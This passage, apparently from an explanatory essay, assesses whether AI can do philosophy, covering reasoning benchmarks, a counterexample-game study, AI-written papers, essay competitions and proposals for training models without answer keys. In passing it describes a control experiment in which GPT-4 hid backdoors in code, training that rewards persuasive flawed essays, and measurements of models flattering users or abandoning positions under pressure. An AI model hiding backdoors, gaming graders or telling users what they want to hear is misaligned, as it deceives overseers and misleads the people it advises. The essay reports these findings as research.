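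Questions about what either theory recommends, or about the two-thirds threshold, have definite answers, but philosophers still disagree about what the copies should do. According to Epoch AI, DTBench scores models on 407 questions with correct answers and includes another 130 unscored questions about attitudes. Random guessing would score 40%. Oesterheld, who has published on decision theory, wrote the vast majority of the questions, and Emery Cooper checked all the answers.

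### Scores up to August 2026

The Conceptual Reasoning Index combines the three tests, with LMCA counting for 60% and ACCoRD and DTBench for 20% each. Random guessing scores 0. An ideal judge would get about 85 on LMCA and 100 on the other two, so the highest realistic score is about 91 (0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100).

On 10 August 2026, the best score was 73.6, by Claude Opus 5, with a margin of error of 2.1 points. Cooper and colleagues found that scores had risen roughly linearly since late 2024 and showed no sign of levelling off. Models released since then aren't included, so the best models now score higher if the trend has continued. The team loosely expected models to start reaching LMCA's ceiling about a year after the announcement.

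Claude Fable 5 answered 98% of the DTBench questions correctly, so that test is nearly solved. If Opus 5 did about as well, it got around 19 of its 73.6 points from DTBench and about 54 from LMCA and ACCoRD, where an ideal judge could get 71. DTBench is also the test most like an ordinary exam, so including it in the overall score makes models look somewhat better at judging disputed arguments than they are.

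Fable 5, Muse Spark 1.2 and Gemini 3.6 Flash were their companies' strongest models on many other tests but not on this index. Fable 5's score is also based partly on Opus 5's answers, which the researchers used wherever Fable 5 refused to answer. In 2025, letting models reason at length before rating an objection made little difference. The team's best guess was that models had learned this kind of reasoning mainly on mathematics and programming, and that it didn't carry over to philosophy.

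Supporters and opponents of improving AI's conceptual reasoning agree that it is a weak point. *A Basic Case Against Differentially Accelerating Conceptual Reasoning* (williawa, 2026) argues that this weakness is a large part of what makes current AI systems safe.

Anthropic helped create the index and also makes the model with the highest score. Epoch AI publishes scores for LMCA and DTBench too, but it copies them from the index's own leaderboard, so they aren't independent confirmation. LMCA isn't public, though researchers can ask Redwood for access. Restricting access makes it harder for outsiders to check the ratings, but less likely that models have seen the answers in training.

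### Do the experts agree with each other?

Emery Cooper rated all but 16 of the 1,461 objections and supplied about two-thirds of all the ratings. A high LMCA score therefore mostly means that a model can predict one researcher's judgements. The score is still useful if other experts judge the objections similarly.

The 2025 paper has the most detailed evidence on this. The table shows the average gap between Cooper's first ratings and those of three colleagues, with the different scores combined on a scale from 0 to 1. It also shows the gap for GPT-5, the best model at the time, on the same objections.

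| Colleague | Objections | Colleague's gap from Cooper | GPT-5's gap from Cooper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caspar Oesterheld | 209 | 0.139 | 0.208 |
| Alexander Kastner | 127 | 0.159 | 0.204 |
| Chi Nguyen | 103 | 0.151 | 0.211 |

The researchers agreed with each other more closely than the model agreed with Cooper, though not by a huge margin. In a further test, all four researchers rated 52 objections without seeing each other's scores, and two more people rated some of the objections. The group then discussed the ratings for seven or eight hours, with instructions to change a score only for a good reason, not just because others disagreed.

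Before the discussion, each person's ratings differed from the group's eventual average by 0.08 to 0.13. Afterwards they differed by 0.06 to 0.07, compared with 0.17 for GPT-5. The earlier figures are better evidence that people can judge arguments independently, because colleagues who talk for hours may persuade each other of the same mistake. Raters largely agreed on the strength of one objection even though they held opposite views about whether its conclusion was true, which is the most encouraging result for the original idea.

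Most of the large disagreements came from different readings of the text and got much smaller once the raters had discussed them, but three stayed large. In one, the text claimed that only interference by others can make people less free, so poverty doesn't. The objection was that if one person is born without legs and another has their legs removed at birth by the government, it would be odd to call only one of them unfree to walk. Four raters scored this between 0.35 and 0.78, depending largely on how convincing they found the comparison. Another text proposed forcing every district to match the country's ethnic mix, and the objection was that people have a right to choose where they live. Scores ranged from 0.13 to 0.70 because the raters disagreed about how far the author would already have taken that right into account.

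Cause prioritization relies on arguments with both of these problems. Many arguments about animals use comparisons that some people find compelling and others don't. Arguments about extinction often depend on what a rater takes for granted. One objection in LMCA uses a person-affecting view, on which an act can be wrong only if it is worse for somebody in particular. Many people find this view plausible at first, but philosophers have raised serious problems for it, and the raters sometimes disagreed about how much those problems should count against the objection. The same view can greatly reduce the value of preventing extinction, since people who never exist aren't worse off. An AI judge trained to match Cooper's ratings would also learn how much weight Cooper gives to the problems with this view.

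The experts at Redwood also agree with each other much more than The Unjournal's reviewers did. If raters' errors are independent, a ceiling of 0.85 implies a correlation of about 0.72 (0.85 squared) between two raters, compared with 0.43 for The Unjournal's reviewers. The two figures use different kinds of correlation, and a whole paper is harder to sum up in one number than a short objection. Redwood's raters also had a detailed shared rubric and worked closely together, so some of their agreement may come from that rather than from arguments being easy to judge.

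### What a high score could hide

A model might do well on LMCA by recognising who wrote an objection. Cooper and colleagues warn that objections by language models are disproportionately weak, while the long ones written by the researchers themselves are almost always strong and have a distinctive style. They hid the source from raters, apart from some early cases, but admit it was often obvious anyway. A model could learn to prefer careful human prose and get many ratings right without following the arguments. This could be tested by rewriting every objection in the same style, without changing its content, and seeing how far the model's scores fall.

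It is also easier to tell a careful objection from a hopeless one than to rank two decent ones. One measure in the 2025 paper compared only objections to the same text, but few texts had a good mix of strong and weak ones. The current score pools all the objections, so a model can get much of its score by spotting the bad ones. That ability would still help GiveWell's staff, who had to pick a few useful AI criticisms out of many unhelpful ones. It would help much less with the final choice between two serious arguments. Human raters also found it hardest to settle on a score when it fell between 0.2 and 0.8.

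Many of the criticisms GiveWell received also made false factual claims, which LMCA barely tests for. Raters only have to check factual claims when that is easy, and can otherwise go by how likely a claim seems, so an objection that cited plausible but non-existent focus groups could score well.

The raters also have similar backgrounds. Cooper, Oesterheld, Kastner and Nguyen, who gave 95% of the ratings in the 2025 version, all work at Redwood. According to the paper, other raters might have produced different results. Academic philosophers may well have different standards, which can also change. Weinberg (2026), in *A Failure of Expectation Calibration*, describes a three-year study by Yibo Meng and colleagues in which 16 philosophy scholars assessed anonymised philosophical responses. As the scholars got used to AI and recognised its formal skill, they became stricter about what counted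 as genuinely philosophical thinking. The group was small, and LMCA's narrower questions leave less room for such shifts. Still, having philosophers from several traditions rate the 52 objections would show how much the ceiling of 85 depends on the raters.

Even a perfect judge of objections wouldn't settle what a donor should do. Suppose the best objection to an essay in favour of bed nets scores 0.6 and the best objection to an essay in favour of hen campaigns scores 0.4. The donor can't conclude that the hen campaign is the better choice, because each score only measures the damage to one essay. Nets could still be the best use of the money even if that essay defends them poorly.

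## Can AI produce philosophical work of its own?

People can often recognise a good objection that they couldn't have come up with, and the same may be true of AI systems. A high LMCA score shows that a model can predict how experts will rate objections, but not that it can come up with a good one that nobody has raised before.

Producing philosophy also takes several abilities, and a model could be good at one and bad at the others. Suppose a philosopher working for a donor notices that a definition of suffering covers plants that react to being cut. Someone then has to repair the definition and check the rest of a long argument to make sure the new version still covers hens. Someone might also ask a new question, such as whether a single weight is the right way to compare species.

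### The Counterexample Game

In Plato's *Republic*, Socrates considers the suggestion that justice means paying back what you owe. He asks whether you should return a weapon to a friend who has gone mad since lending it to you. Philosophers still work this way. One proposes a definition, another gives a counterexample, and someone tries to repair the definition.

In *The Counterexample Game*, Drucker and Mahowald (2026) had language models challenge and revise definitions of 20 concepts, ten nouns and ten verbs. Drucker, a philosopher, wrote a simple starting definition for each. A friend, for example, was "a person you like who also likes you". One instance of a model described a realistic case that the definition would get wrong, another instance revised the definition, and the process repeated. The instance revising the definition wasn't allowed to switch to a different concept, make the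 definition trivial or merely list exceptions.

In one version, Claude Opus 4.5 did both jobs in chains of ten rounds, 1,200 rounds in all. In the other, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.0 Flash took turns at random in chains of 50 rounds, 6,000 rounds in all. In half the chains, the models saw every earlier round, and in the other half they saw only the current definition.

The chain for "game" began with the definition "a game is an activity done for fun". The first counterexample was a stressed professional poker player who isn't enjoying the game. Poker is still a game, so the definition is too narrow. All five human raters (the two researchers and three philosophy graduate students) accepted this counterexample, as did Opus 4.5, which also served as a judge.

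After a repair, the next counterexample was children's make-believe with no fixed rules. It is a counterexample only if this kind of make-believe is a game, and four of the five raters said it isn't. Opus accepted it, arguing that developmental psychologists, game theorists and ordinary speakers all count make-believe as a game. If the four raters are right, changing the definition to include make-believe would make it worse. But "game" is famously hard to define. Wittgenstein argued that games have only a family resemblance and no single feature in common, though other philosophers have defended a definition.

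The raters judged 60 counterexamples from early rounds of the Opus chains without knowing which round each came from. On average they accepted 32%, while Opus accepted 60%. Any two raters gave the same verdict on between 57% and 78% of the cases. Opus matched the majority verdict 68% of the time, which is within that range, but in 96 of its 108 disagreements with individual raters, it accepted a counterexample that the rater rejected.

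By these figures, if Opus filtered the counterexamples and the repairer saw only those it accepted, the share that a typical rater would also accept would rise from 32% to about 47%. More than half the repairs would still respond to counterexamples that a typical rater would reject.

Longer chains didn't help. In the mixed-model chains, the average definition grew from 11 words to 95. Its accuracy, as rated by Opus, rose modestly in the first two rounds and then levelled off, while its conciseness rating fell from 4.9 out of 5 to 1.7. Despite the rules, the definitions turned into lists of special cases. The share of counterexamples that Opus judged valid fell from 48% to 9%. The models were probably missing flaws rather than running out of flaws to find, because the definitions' rated accuracy had stopped improving long before.

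The models were also inconsistent. In the Opus chains, the requirement that an expert understand principles, and not just know facts, appeared and disappeared about four times per chain. Showing the models the earlier rounds made almost no difference to how many of their counterexamples were valid.

Drucker and Mahowald didn't have people play under the same conditions, so nobody knows whether philosophers would do better in 50 quick rounds. Philosophers have improved their definitions of causation, but over a much longer period. Newer models have since replaced all four that Drucker and Mahowald tested. One of the four, Opus 4.5, was Anthropic's most capable model at the time, but the company has now released Opus 5, which leads the Conceptual Reasoning Index. The results are best read as a record of how models from 2024 and 2025 failed, and a rerun would show whether current models still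 fail.

### Has an AI found a new argument?

AI systems have solved famous open problems in mathematics, but as of October 2026 Strohmaier knew of no comparable case in philosophy. A few points in GiveWell's AI-generated critiques were new to its staff, but they were about evidence, not philosophy.

The study by Yibo Meng and colleagues, in which 16 philosophy scholars became stricter about what counts as philosophical thinking, comes closer. In interviews over three years, the scholars consistently denied that AI could have the standing of a philosopher. But when they rated responses without knowing who wrote them, they credited the AI with forms of originality usually associated with human philosophers. The researchers concluded that the scholars weren't updating their beliefs as the systems improved. They also suggested that the study had prompted the scholars to think harder about what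 is distinctively human in philosophy, such as the experience of having a body. Weinberg considered a less flattering explanation, that the scholars were defensively changing their criteria to exclude AI, and thought there might be some truth in both.

The blind ratings are the better evidence of what the models could do, but a response can seem original to a rater who hasn't read the paper the model learned it from. Establishing that an argument is new requires searching the literature for earlier versions.

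An older blind comparison tested whether a model could imitate a philosopher. The Splintered Mind's *Results* (2022) describes how Anna Strasser, Matthew Crosby and a colleague trained GPT-3, an early language model, on most of Daniel Dennett's writing, with his permission. They then asked Dennett and the model the same ten philosophical questions. Even experts on Dennett had difficulty telling the answers apart. This was remarkable in 2022, but the test favored unoriginal answers, because a program imitating Dennett does best by giving the kind of answer he would already give.

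AI may also have produced new arguments that no one has reported. Loi (2025), in *The Journal of Prompt-Engineered Philosophy*, points out that academic publishers increasingly require authors to disclose help from AI, but disclosure damages authors' reputations, especially when the help was substantial. A philosopher who got an excellent new argument from a chatbot would have a reason not to say so. So the lack of documented cases is weaker evidence than it would be in mathematics, where AI companies are eager to announce their successes.

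### AI-written papers in journals

In August 2026, *Philosophy & Public Affairs* knowingly published an article that Claude had mostly written. Goldstein, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, says in *Philosophy Journal Publishes Largely AI-Authored Article* that he supplied the thesis and worked with Claude the way "a heavy-handed supervisor" in some fields works with a doctoral student. He narrowed the topic, developed some of the arguments, corrected errors and edited some of the writing. The journal lists him as the only author and mentions Claude in the acknowledgements.

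The article shows that, with an expert in charge, a model can write most of a paper that a respected journal will publish. It provides little evidence about whether Claude could have found the thesis or noticed the errors that Goldstein corrected. Even picking the most promising of five topics suggested by a model takes philosophical skill. The journal's editor also knew about Claude's role and described the publication as an experiment, so publication was not a blind judgment of the paper's quality.

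Later that month the journal decided to prohibit AI-authored content. According to Daily Nous' *After Experiment, Journal Decides to Prohibit AI-Authored Content*, its stated reason is that journals identify talented researchers as well as spreading knowledge, and that there are few other ways to identify them. That reason would apply even if AI wrote excellent philosophy, so the ban isn't evidence that the article was bad.

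Many other papers contain AI text. *Around 12% of philosophy published today might be AI-generated* (Noichl, 2026) used AI-detection software to check 11,954 philosophy papers published since 2021. The share of text the software flagged began to rise after 2022 and reached about 12% in 2026. *How Much AI-Generated Text Is In Today's Philosophy Journals?* (Daily Nous, 2026) notes that this figure depends on the software and on how many false positives the user will tolerate. Detection also doesn't show whether a model came up with the argument or only edited the author's sentences.

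Publication is weak evidence of quality. Weinberg (2026) writes in *Coordinating the Philosophy Profession's Response to the Use of AI in Research* that AI-generated submissions have flooded some journals, and that some referees use AI to write their reports. If people submit enough mediocre papers, a few will get through. The Prindle Institute (2026), in a discussion of suspected AI errors in a medical ethics paper, saw signs of a wider breakdown in quality control.

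### How good do philosophers think AI is?

Opinions vary widely. Rebecca Lowe, who has a doctorate in philosophy, made one of the boldest early claims, which became the title of Daily Nous' *Gpt could easily get a PhD on any philosophical topic* (2024). In the same year, Noichl doubted in *The purpose of philosophical AI will be* that language models like those then available could independently produce philosophy interesting enough to be worth reading. Bentham's Bulldog, a pseudonymous blogger who was visiting Forethought, gave a more recent estimate in a guest post, *Can AI do philosophy?* The philosopher Daniel Kaufman took the most hostile of these views in *Some skepticism about AI enthusiasm among philosophers* (2026).

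| Date | Who | View |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Noichl | Models repeat stale arguments and struggle to keep long ones coherent |
| December 2024 | Rebecca Lowe, in Daily Nous | OpenAI's o1 model could easily get a doctorate on any philosophical topic |
| July 2026 | Bentham's Bulldog | Models' answers are better than most undergraduates' but worse than doctoral students' |
| August 2026 | Kaufman | AI lacks the feelings and perceptions that much of philosophy depends on |
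| October 2026 | Strohmaier | Many AI-generated papers are of dubious quality, but AI will come to drive a significant part of research |

Lowe rated a 2024 model higher than Bentham's Bulldog rated much better models 19 months later, so they must have been using different standards. Lowe was describing conversations, and added that some professional philosophers had been much more philosophical than the model. A model can be good in conversation, where a person steers and ignores the dull replies, and still be unable to write a thesis. Noichl was more specific in 2024. He found that models had trouble applying a type of argument in an unfamiliar setting, and that when he had several of them debate, they mostly exchanged commonplaces. He also expected such judgements to become outdated quickly, and a stronger reasoning model came out within weeks. The estimate by Bentham's Bulldog is the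 most useful of these for judging recent models, but it is one person's impression of their answers and isn't based on a test.

Kaufman's objection would still apply if the models improved. He thinks philosophy resembles literature more than science because it expresses the outlook and history of the person who writes it. Philosophers have disagreed about free will and the basis of morality for millennia, so he doesn't expect them ever to agree on a body of truths, with or without machines. He also asks how software could help anyone understand things that it can't feel, see or care about. In *What AI philosophers lack*, Chiodo (2026) likewise argues that AI philosophy can't replace human philosophy.

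One reader of Kaufman's piece replied that philosophy's record looks bad only because questions stop counting as philosophy once people answer them. Whether matter is made of atoms used to be a philosophical question. Another reader, A.B. Jimenez-Cordero, suggested that philosophers accumulate a different kind of result, such as knowledge of which arguments fail and why. Much of that work consists of trying objections to a theory until one succeeds, then trying variants of the theory. Jimenez-Cordero expected AI to become superhuman at this because there are so many combinations to try.

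This describes the Counterexample Game almost exactly, and the models in that study did badly at it, mainly because they couldn't tell when an objection had succeeded. Trying thousands of combinations works in mathematics because software can check a proof, but in philosophy somebody has to read the results. Suppose one in 50 of a model's objections is both new and good. An expert who spends ten minutes on each of 1,000 objections would need about 167 hours to find the 20 good ones. If Opus 4.5 filtered the list first, and performed as well as it did in the game, the expert would need 100 hours and would miss two or three of the 20.

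Kaufman's point about feeling matters most to donors when they ask how bad a hen's pain is. A model knows about pain only from what people have written, and none of them has experienced a hen's pain. But human philosophers lack that experience too, and a reader can assess an objection to the weight of 0.03 without knowing whether its author can feel pain.

### The AI Philosophy Competition

Philosophers who disagree about AI have often seen different samples of its work. The first AI Philosophy Competition will have a panel of philosophers read the same essays. Zachary Goodsell, of the National University of Singapore, and Elliott Thornley organised it, with funding from Forethought. They aim to measure AI's philosophical abilities in a way that is "transparent to the philosophical community" (quoted in Weinberg, 2026, *A Request from an AI*).

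Each entrant could submit up to three original essays on any philosophical topic by 31 October 2026. AI had to do most of the writing, though people could give some guidance, and entrants had to explain how they produced each essay. The prizes are $3,000, $2,000 and $1,000, with another $5,000 for creative methods. The judges include David Chalmers, known for his work on consciousness, and Hilary Greaves, who used to direct the Global Priorities Institute. The organisers expect to announce the results at the end of January 2027.

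If the judges think the best essays are good enough for a serious journal, that will be strong evidence that some combination of people and models can produce such work. The methodology reports should help readers see how much the people contributed. An essay produced from a single instruction would be much more impressive than one whose author supplied the thesis and rejected 200 drafts. Because entrants chose their own topics, the reports might also show whether a model can find a question worth asking, which Goldstein's article and the Counterexample Game couldn't test.

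Even a very good winning essay would be weak evidence of the quality of typical AI philosophy, because entrants submit their best attempts and the judges choose the best of those. It also wouldn't show that AI writes better philosophy than people do. The competition has no human essays for comparison, and the judges know that AI did most of the writing, which could make them harsher or more generous. Leiter Reports' *AI Philosophy Competition* (2026) calls the judges good but notes that the panel leans towards technical areas, where language models might be expected to do better. Success in formal epistemology, the mathematical study of rational belief, wouldn't show that a model can write well about what people owe to animals. Poor essays would also be hard to interpret, because a $3,000 prize may not have attracted the people best at getting philosophy out of models.

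The rules allowed autonomous agents to enter, but a human "custodian" had to give a name and email address for each entry. An agent called Clips, running on a DeepSeek model, complained to Weinberg that it couldn't enter its finished essay of about 2,300 words because it could find nobody willing to be its custodian. It argued that the results would show only what an AI does when a human vouches for it. Weinberg wondered whether the message was a hoax, and found the end of the argument muddy. The argument is also weak, because a custodian who only uploads a file doesn't change what the essay says. Still, if Clips' account of itself is true, an AI agent chose a philosophical question about its own situation and defended an answer, although not very well.

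The Marc Sanders Foundation will offer two prizes for philosophy of mind in 2027, and the new one allows but doesn't require help from AI. Entrants must remove anything that would reveal whether they used AI or which model they used (Weinberg, 2026, *Sanders Foundation Adds New Prize for 2027*). The judges could therefore compare AI-assisted essays with purely human ones without knowing which is which. Others could learn from the comparison only if the foundation later found out how the entrants had worked and published that information.

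## How could an AI be trained and trusted on questions with no answer key?

Developers improve a model's reasoning largely through reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem many times, a grader scores each attempt, and the developer adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. In mathematics, the grader can be a program that checks proofs, and a wrong proof scores zero however well it reads. For a question such as whether a donor should mind a 50% chance of helping nobody, the grader has to be a person or another model, and a persuasive mistake can fool either.

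Training could then reward the mistake, as an example with invented scores shows. Suppose a model writes two kinds of essay on the donor's question. The careful kind states that the considerations point both ways, and graders give it 0.7 out of 1. The other kind reaches a firm conclusion by using the word "risk" in two senses. Graders who spot the switch give it 0, and those who miss it give it 1. If four in five graders miss it, the flawed essays average 0.8, so training makes the model write more of them.

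A model that never made such a slip could still go wrong by starting from a false premise. For example, it might treat it as certain from the outset that no creature without language can suffer. It would then give hens a weight of zero and recommend nets, without any error in reasoning. Evidence may not correct the premise, because by Bayes' rule, evidence changes the odds between two hypotheses only if it is more likely under one than under the other. Hens' nerves and behaviour may be evidence about whether they feel pain. But a hen looks and acts the same whether a year of its suffering matters 0.03 or 0.3 times as much as a year of human life, so watching hens can't move a model from one weight to the other.

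### Would philosophical skill come with general intelligence?

Developers may not need to do anything special. Bentham's Bulldog argues that evolution selected people for having descendants, but gave them a general ability to reason that also works on philosophical puzzles. People know many things that nobody can verify, such as that the universe didn't appear five minutes ago looking billions of years old. If humans gained this ability as a by-product, AI might too. Bentham's Bulldog gives perhaps 60% odds that the world could in principle build AI that finds the right answers to important moral questions, and thinks that even if AI fell short, it would probably get closer than people do.

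Another of the essay's examples is that stars still exist after they pass beyond the edge of the visible universe. A reader on Forethought's site replied that people believe this because well-tested physics implies it. If so, the example shows that evidence can support beliefs about things we can't observe, and it is poor support for an ability to reason without evidence.

Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, also expects sufficiently advanced AI to become capable of good philosophy by default. In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, he worries more about whether a capable model will be disposed to reason that way when asked a question. He doubts that every question has an objectively correct answer. People who ask whether medical experiments on pigs are acceptable are extending moral ideas they learned from more familiar cases, and different people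 could extend them differently without making an error. If so, teaching philosophy to an AI is less like teaching it physics and more like raising it in a particular culture, and developers have to choose which culture.

General intelligence would give the model that denies suffering to creatures without language some reason to revise its beliefs if it also believes that newborn babies suffer, since the two beliefs contradict each other. It could drop its rule about language or add an exception for creatures that will learn to talk. Either change would make its beliefs consistent, but only the first would allow it to accept that hens suffer. Bentham's Bulldog concedes that reflection might produce only consistency, but hopes that AI would start from better intuitions because it would lack common human biases, such as neglecting the size of a problem that is too large to picture. The same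 essay also relies on AI learning human intuitions from human writing, such as that pointless pain is bad, but AI could easily learn human biases the same way.

### A ladder of graders

Bentham's Bulldog also describes a more deliberate method. Human philosophers design tests and grade a first generation of models, and developers train the models to earn higher grades until the best ones are somewhat better than the philosophers. Those models then grade the next generation, and so on. The graders mark the quality of the reasoning and try to ignore whether they agree with the conclusion. Developers could run this process several times separately and put the most trust in the conclusions that the runs converge on.

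The ladder works only if graders can recognise philosophy that is better than their own. Bentham's Bulldog thinks they can, since many people can tell that Derek Parfit's work is excellent without being able to match it. A reader of the essay found this far from obvious, and Fin Moorhouse, in an interview with its author for Forethought's podcast, doubted that models can grade each other as well as the plan requires. Some evidence supports his doubt. In the Counterexample Game, Claude Opus 4.5 accepted nearly twice as many counterexamples as human raters did, so it was a poor judge even of work at its own level.

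Mistakes could also build up from one generation to the next. If each generation has a 10% chance of acquiring a new blind spot, the chance that ten generations acquire none is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35%. Later graders would be unlikely to notice a blind spot they had inherited. To catch one, a company would need human philosophers to keep checking samples from later generations, but philosophers get worse at this as the models improve.

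A false starting belief could survive every generation of training. If graders ignore conclusions, a brilliant defence of the rule about language gets full marks each time. If they mark it down because they find the conclusion absurd, they pass their own intuitions on to later generations. Those intuitions may be good, but European graders in 1600 would probably have marked down an attack on the divine right of kings. Moorhouse and his guest also discussed the danger that selecting against moral conclusions that seem weird to humans could lock in something mediocre.

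Bentham's Bulldog accepts that an ideal Kantian might be no better or worse a philosopher than an ideal utilitarian, in which case greater philosophical skill would never settle which theory is right. Bentham's Bulldog replies that people with enough skill in biology can see that evolution is true, and enough skill in philosophy may likewise let them see which moral theory is true. But this comparison assumes that philosophers have evidence to test moral theories against, as biologists had fossils and living species.

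### Choosing ways of reasoning by their results

Carl Shulman, a researcher known for detailed scenarios of advanced AI, wants to use questions that do have answers. The plan he described to 80,000 Hours in July 2024 has roughly six steps:

1. Write down many sets of reasoning rules in ordinary language, such as "state your hypothesis before you see the data" or "ask whether you would accept this argument if it helped the other political side".
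2. Train AI systems to follow each set, and have another AI check that they do. Anthropic already uses a similar method, constitutional AI, to train models to follow written rules of conduct.
3. Test the systems on questions with known answers.
4. Keep the set of rules that does best, and prefer a short one, because a long enough rule book could simply contain the answers.
5. Reward an AI for deceiving people while obeying the rules, and improve the rules until it can't.
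6. Apply the surviving rules to questions that nobody can check.

In the version by Bentham's Bulldog, the sets also differ in how much weight they give to intuition, how much they favour simplicity over fit with the data, and whether judgements about particular cases count for more than general principles.

Shulman's evidence that rules can matter this much comes from science. By his account, only about half the studies in prestigious journals may replicate. Some journals now accept or reject a study based on its plan, before anyone knows the result, and studies published this way seem to replicate about as often as they should. For the fifth step, he points to an experiment by Redwood Research in which GPT-4 tried to hide backdoors in programs while the researchers tested procedures for getting correct programs without backdoors. The researchers made progress but didn't stop every backdoor.

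For practice on harder questions, Shulman suggests giving an AI only what people knew in 1900 and asking it to predict quantum mechanics. He says there can't be many such tests, because training a model on the right answer about quantum mechanics partly gives away whether nuclear weapons are possible. Developers could score a model's predictions about the love lives of 100 million separate people, but there has been only one history of physics and one world economy.

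The plan also depends on whether methods that work on checkable questions work on uncheckable ones. The philosopher Timothy Williamson would be fairly optimistic. According to the April 2026 post *Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct*, he regards philosophy as a science much like the others, though, like mathematics, not a natural one. The main sceptic is Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about philosophy and AI. In the discussion under his 2019 essay *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy*, Dai says he wants people to understand what they are doing when they do philosophy at least as well as they now understand what they are doing when they do mathematics or science. Without that understanding, nobody can say which lessons from science should carry over.

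Even if Williamson is right, the tests can't distinguish between rules that differ only on uncheckable questions. Suppose the best ten sets of rules forecast elections and solve physics problems equally well. Six lead to a weight of 0.03 for hens, and four lead to a weight of zero because they include the belief that only creatures with language suffer. The plan gives no reason to prefer the six. Bentham's Bulldog suggests mixing the views of several top systems, which would give hens a weight between the two, but the figure would then depend on how many sets of each kind somebody happened to write.

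Readers on Forethought's site suggested a partial fix, which is to test the systems on philosophical cases where people are already confident of the answer. One commenter suggested also asking whether the rules themselves seem plausible, because good reasoning involves more than extrapolating from solved examples. Both ideas would improve the plan, and both would reintroduce human intuitions. They could rule out a system that denies that babies suffer, but would help much less in choosing between 0.03 and 0.3.

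### Ratings, planted errors and formal definitions

Developers could instead collect and train on many more expert ratings of arguments, like the 2,140 in LMCA. At ten minutes each, fifty times as many ratings (107,000) would take one expert about ten years of full-time work, or 50 experts a few months, which an AI company could afford. Having many raters would reduce random errors, but the model would still learn errors that all the raters share as if they were good judgement.

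Dai argues in his essay that training on ratings would also miss much of philosophical reasoning, which he divides into three parts. People propose new ideas and arguments, evaluate the ones they have, and are changed by doing both, which affects the ideas that later occur to them and seem plausible. Ratings mainly teach the second part. There are few examples of important new ideas to learn from, and nobody can record the gradual changes in people's heads. Dai thinks it might work to train a model to evaluate arguments and then have a computer search for the argument it scores highest, but he sees no basis for confidence that leaving out the other two parts would avoid disaster.

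Choosing the argument with the highest score also selects for the evaluator's mistakes. If the evaluator's errors are random and vary as much as the quality of the arguments, and both follow a bell curve, then on average half of the winning argument's lead in score over a typical one is error. Training can make this worse, because a model trained against the evaluator for long enough can learn which tricks reliably raise its score.

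Winners of the 2024 essay competition suggested additions to these methods. Chris Leong considered training a model to imitate wise people. Dai's third part is a serious obstacle to this, because a model can copy what wise people write without copying how a lifetime of reading and argument changed their judgement. Gabriel Recchia's datasets for spotting errors and misleading statements are more modest and more practical. For example, someone can edit a sound essay so that "risk" changes meaning partway through, and record where the change happens. There is then an answer key for finding the error, even though there is still none for the essay's conclusion. But a model could get very good at finding planted errors and still miss a false premise that the people who built the dataset also believed.

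Thane Ruthenis tried to turn one part of philosophy into mathematics. He thinks the core of philosophy is finding good concepts for a subject that has none, and he offers a test for them. Let L₁, L₂ and so on be the details of some set of things, and let H be the proposed concepts. The concepts are good if, once H is known, the details give no further information about each other:

P(L₁, L₂, …, Lₙ | H) = P(L₁ | H) × P(L₂ | H) × … × P(Lₙ | H)

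Limping, guarding a wound and avoiding the place where an injury happened tend to go together in animals. If knowing how much pain an animal is in fully explains why, then "pain" passes the test for those behaviours. Phlogiston, the substance that early chemists thought burning materials released, was a bad concept because it had to have positive weight to explain some experiments and negative weight to explain others. Software could apply this test to data without a philosopher. But the test picks out concepts that describe the world efficiently, and a model with a perfect concept of pain could still treat a hen's pain as unimportant.

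Dai compares philosophy to a computation that can revise its answer forever. It may eventually settle on the right answer, but it gives no signal when it has. Understanding the process itself would help, and Forethought's *Could AI help solve philosophy?*, a June 2026 interview with Dai, discusses whether people need that understanding before they can trust AI on crucial questions. In *Wei Dai's Shortform*, Dai thinks that gaining it may take at least several decades. Carlsmith thinks that requiring it first is too demanding, because humanity has always taken its next few steps without knowing the whole path, and AI can often ask people when it is unsure. Proceeding this way is reasonable for a donor who gives away one million dollars and can change course next year, but less so for irreversible decisions.

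### Flattery and pressure

However well a model reasons, it may tell a donor what they want to hear. Models learn partly from the approval of human raters, who tend to like agreement. *Beyond Social Pressure* (Au and Noronha, 2026) cites two earlier measurements of this flattery. In the SycEval test, leading models of the time gave way to a user's challenge on questions of fact in 58% of cases, including cases where the model changed a wrong answer to a right one. In the ELEPHANT test, models giving personal advice protected the user's self-image 45 percentage points more than humans did. A donor who mentions keeping rescued hens may therefore get a different ranking of causes from one who mentions a trip to a malaria ward.

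Au and Noronha's own study used philosophical arguments to pressure models to change their views. They wrote or generated 90 questions on facts, ethics, safety, social norms and the models themselves. Each model first stated its view, for example on whether a commitment to avoiding harm is reasonable. In a separate prompt, it read an argument that undermined the basis for holding any such view. One argument, based on Daniel Dennett's theory of consciousness, was that a stable commitment is only a story told afterwards about many competing processes. GPT-4o then judged whether the model had weakened or dropped its view.

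| Model | Gave some ground | Gave way completely |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3 Super 120B | 23.3% | 10.0% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, low reasoning | 28.9% | 2.2% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, medium reasoning | 36.7% | 1.1% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 45.6% | 2.2% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 55.6% | 5.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 61.1% | 6.7% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 68.9% | 6.7% |
| Ministral 8B | 86.7% | 12.2% |

The first column includes partial concessions, which are hard to judge. Two people who labelled the same 30 answers agreed on only 70% of them. Nemotron conceded least often, but nearly half of its concessions were complete. It also did worst of the four models that faced a second argument in the same conversation, moving further from its original view 32% of the time, while Mistral Small moved back towards its original view 51% of the time. DeepSeek conceded at least partly to 77% of arguments that it had no right to treat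 its own reasoning as authoritative, compared with 30% to 39% for other kinds of argument.

These are all open-weight models, and most are small or old by December 2026 standards, so the percentages are no guide to the best current systems. The study's definition of failure is also a problem, because a philosopher who reads a good new argument ought to give some ground. Au and Noronha found that an instruction to keep to well-reasoned positions was among the best remedies for models that people reach through a company's service, but the same instruction might also prevent a model from changing its position in response to sound objections. A better test would pair sound objections with equally eloquent unsound ones and measure how much more often the sound ones succeed.

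A more capable model might influence its user unintentionally. Carlsmith describes an AI that seeks people's guidance but can predict that they will give opposite answers depending on how it explains the issue. Asking the donor for their moral weights wouldn't be neutral if the wording of the question determined the weights.

### Values from the developer

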